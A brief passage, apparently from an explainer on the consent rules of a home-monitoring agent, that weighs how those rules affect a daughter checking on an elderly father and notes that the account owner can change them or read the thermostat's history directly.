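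Under these rules, a daughter who wants to know whether her father is up would need his agreement in advance, and he may no longer be able to give it. The account owner may also be able to change the rules, or to read the chart in the thermostat's history or the supplier's app without asking the agent.
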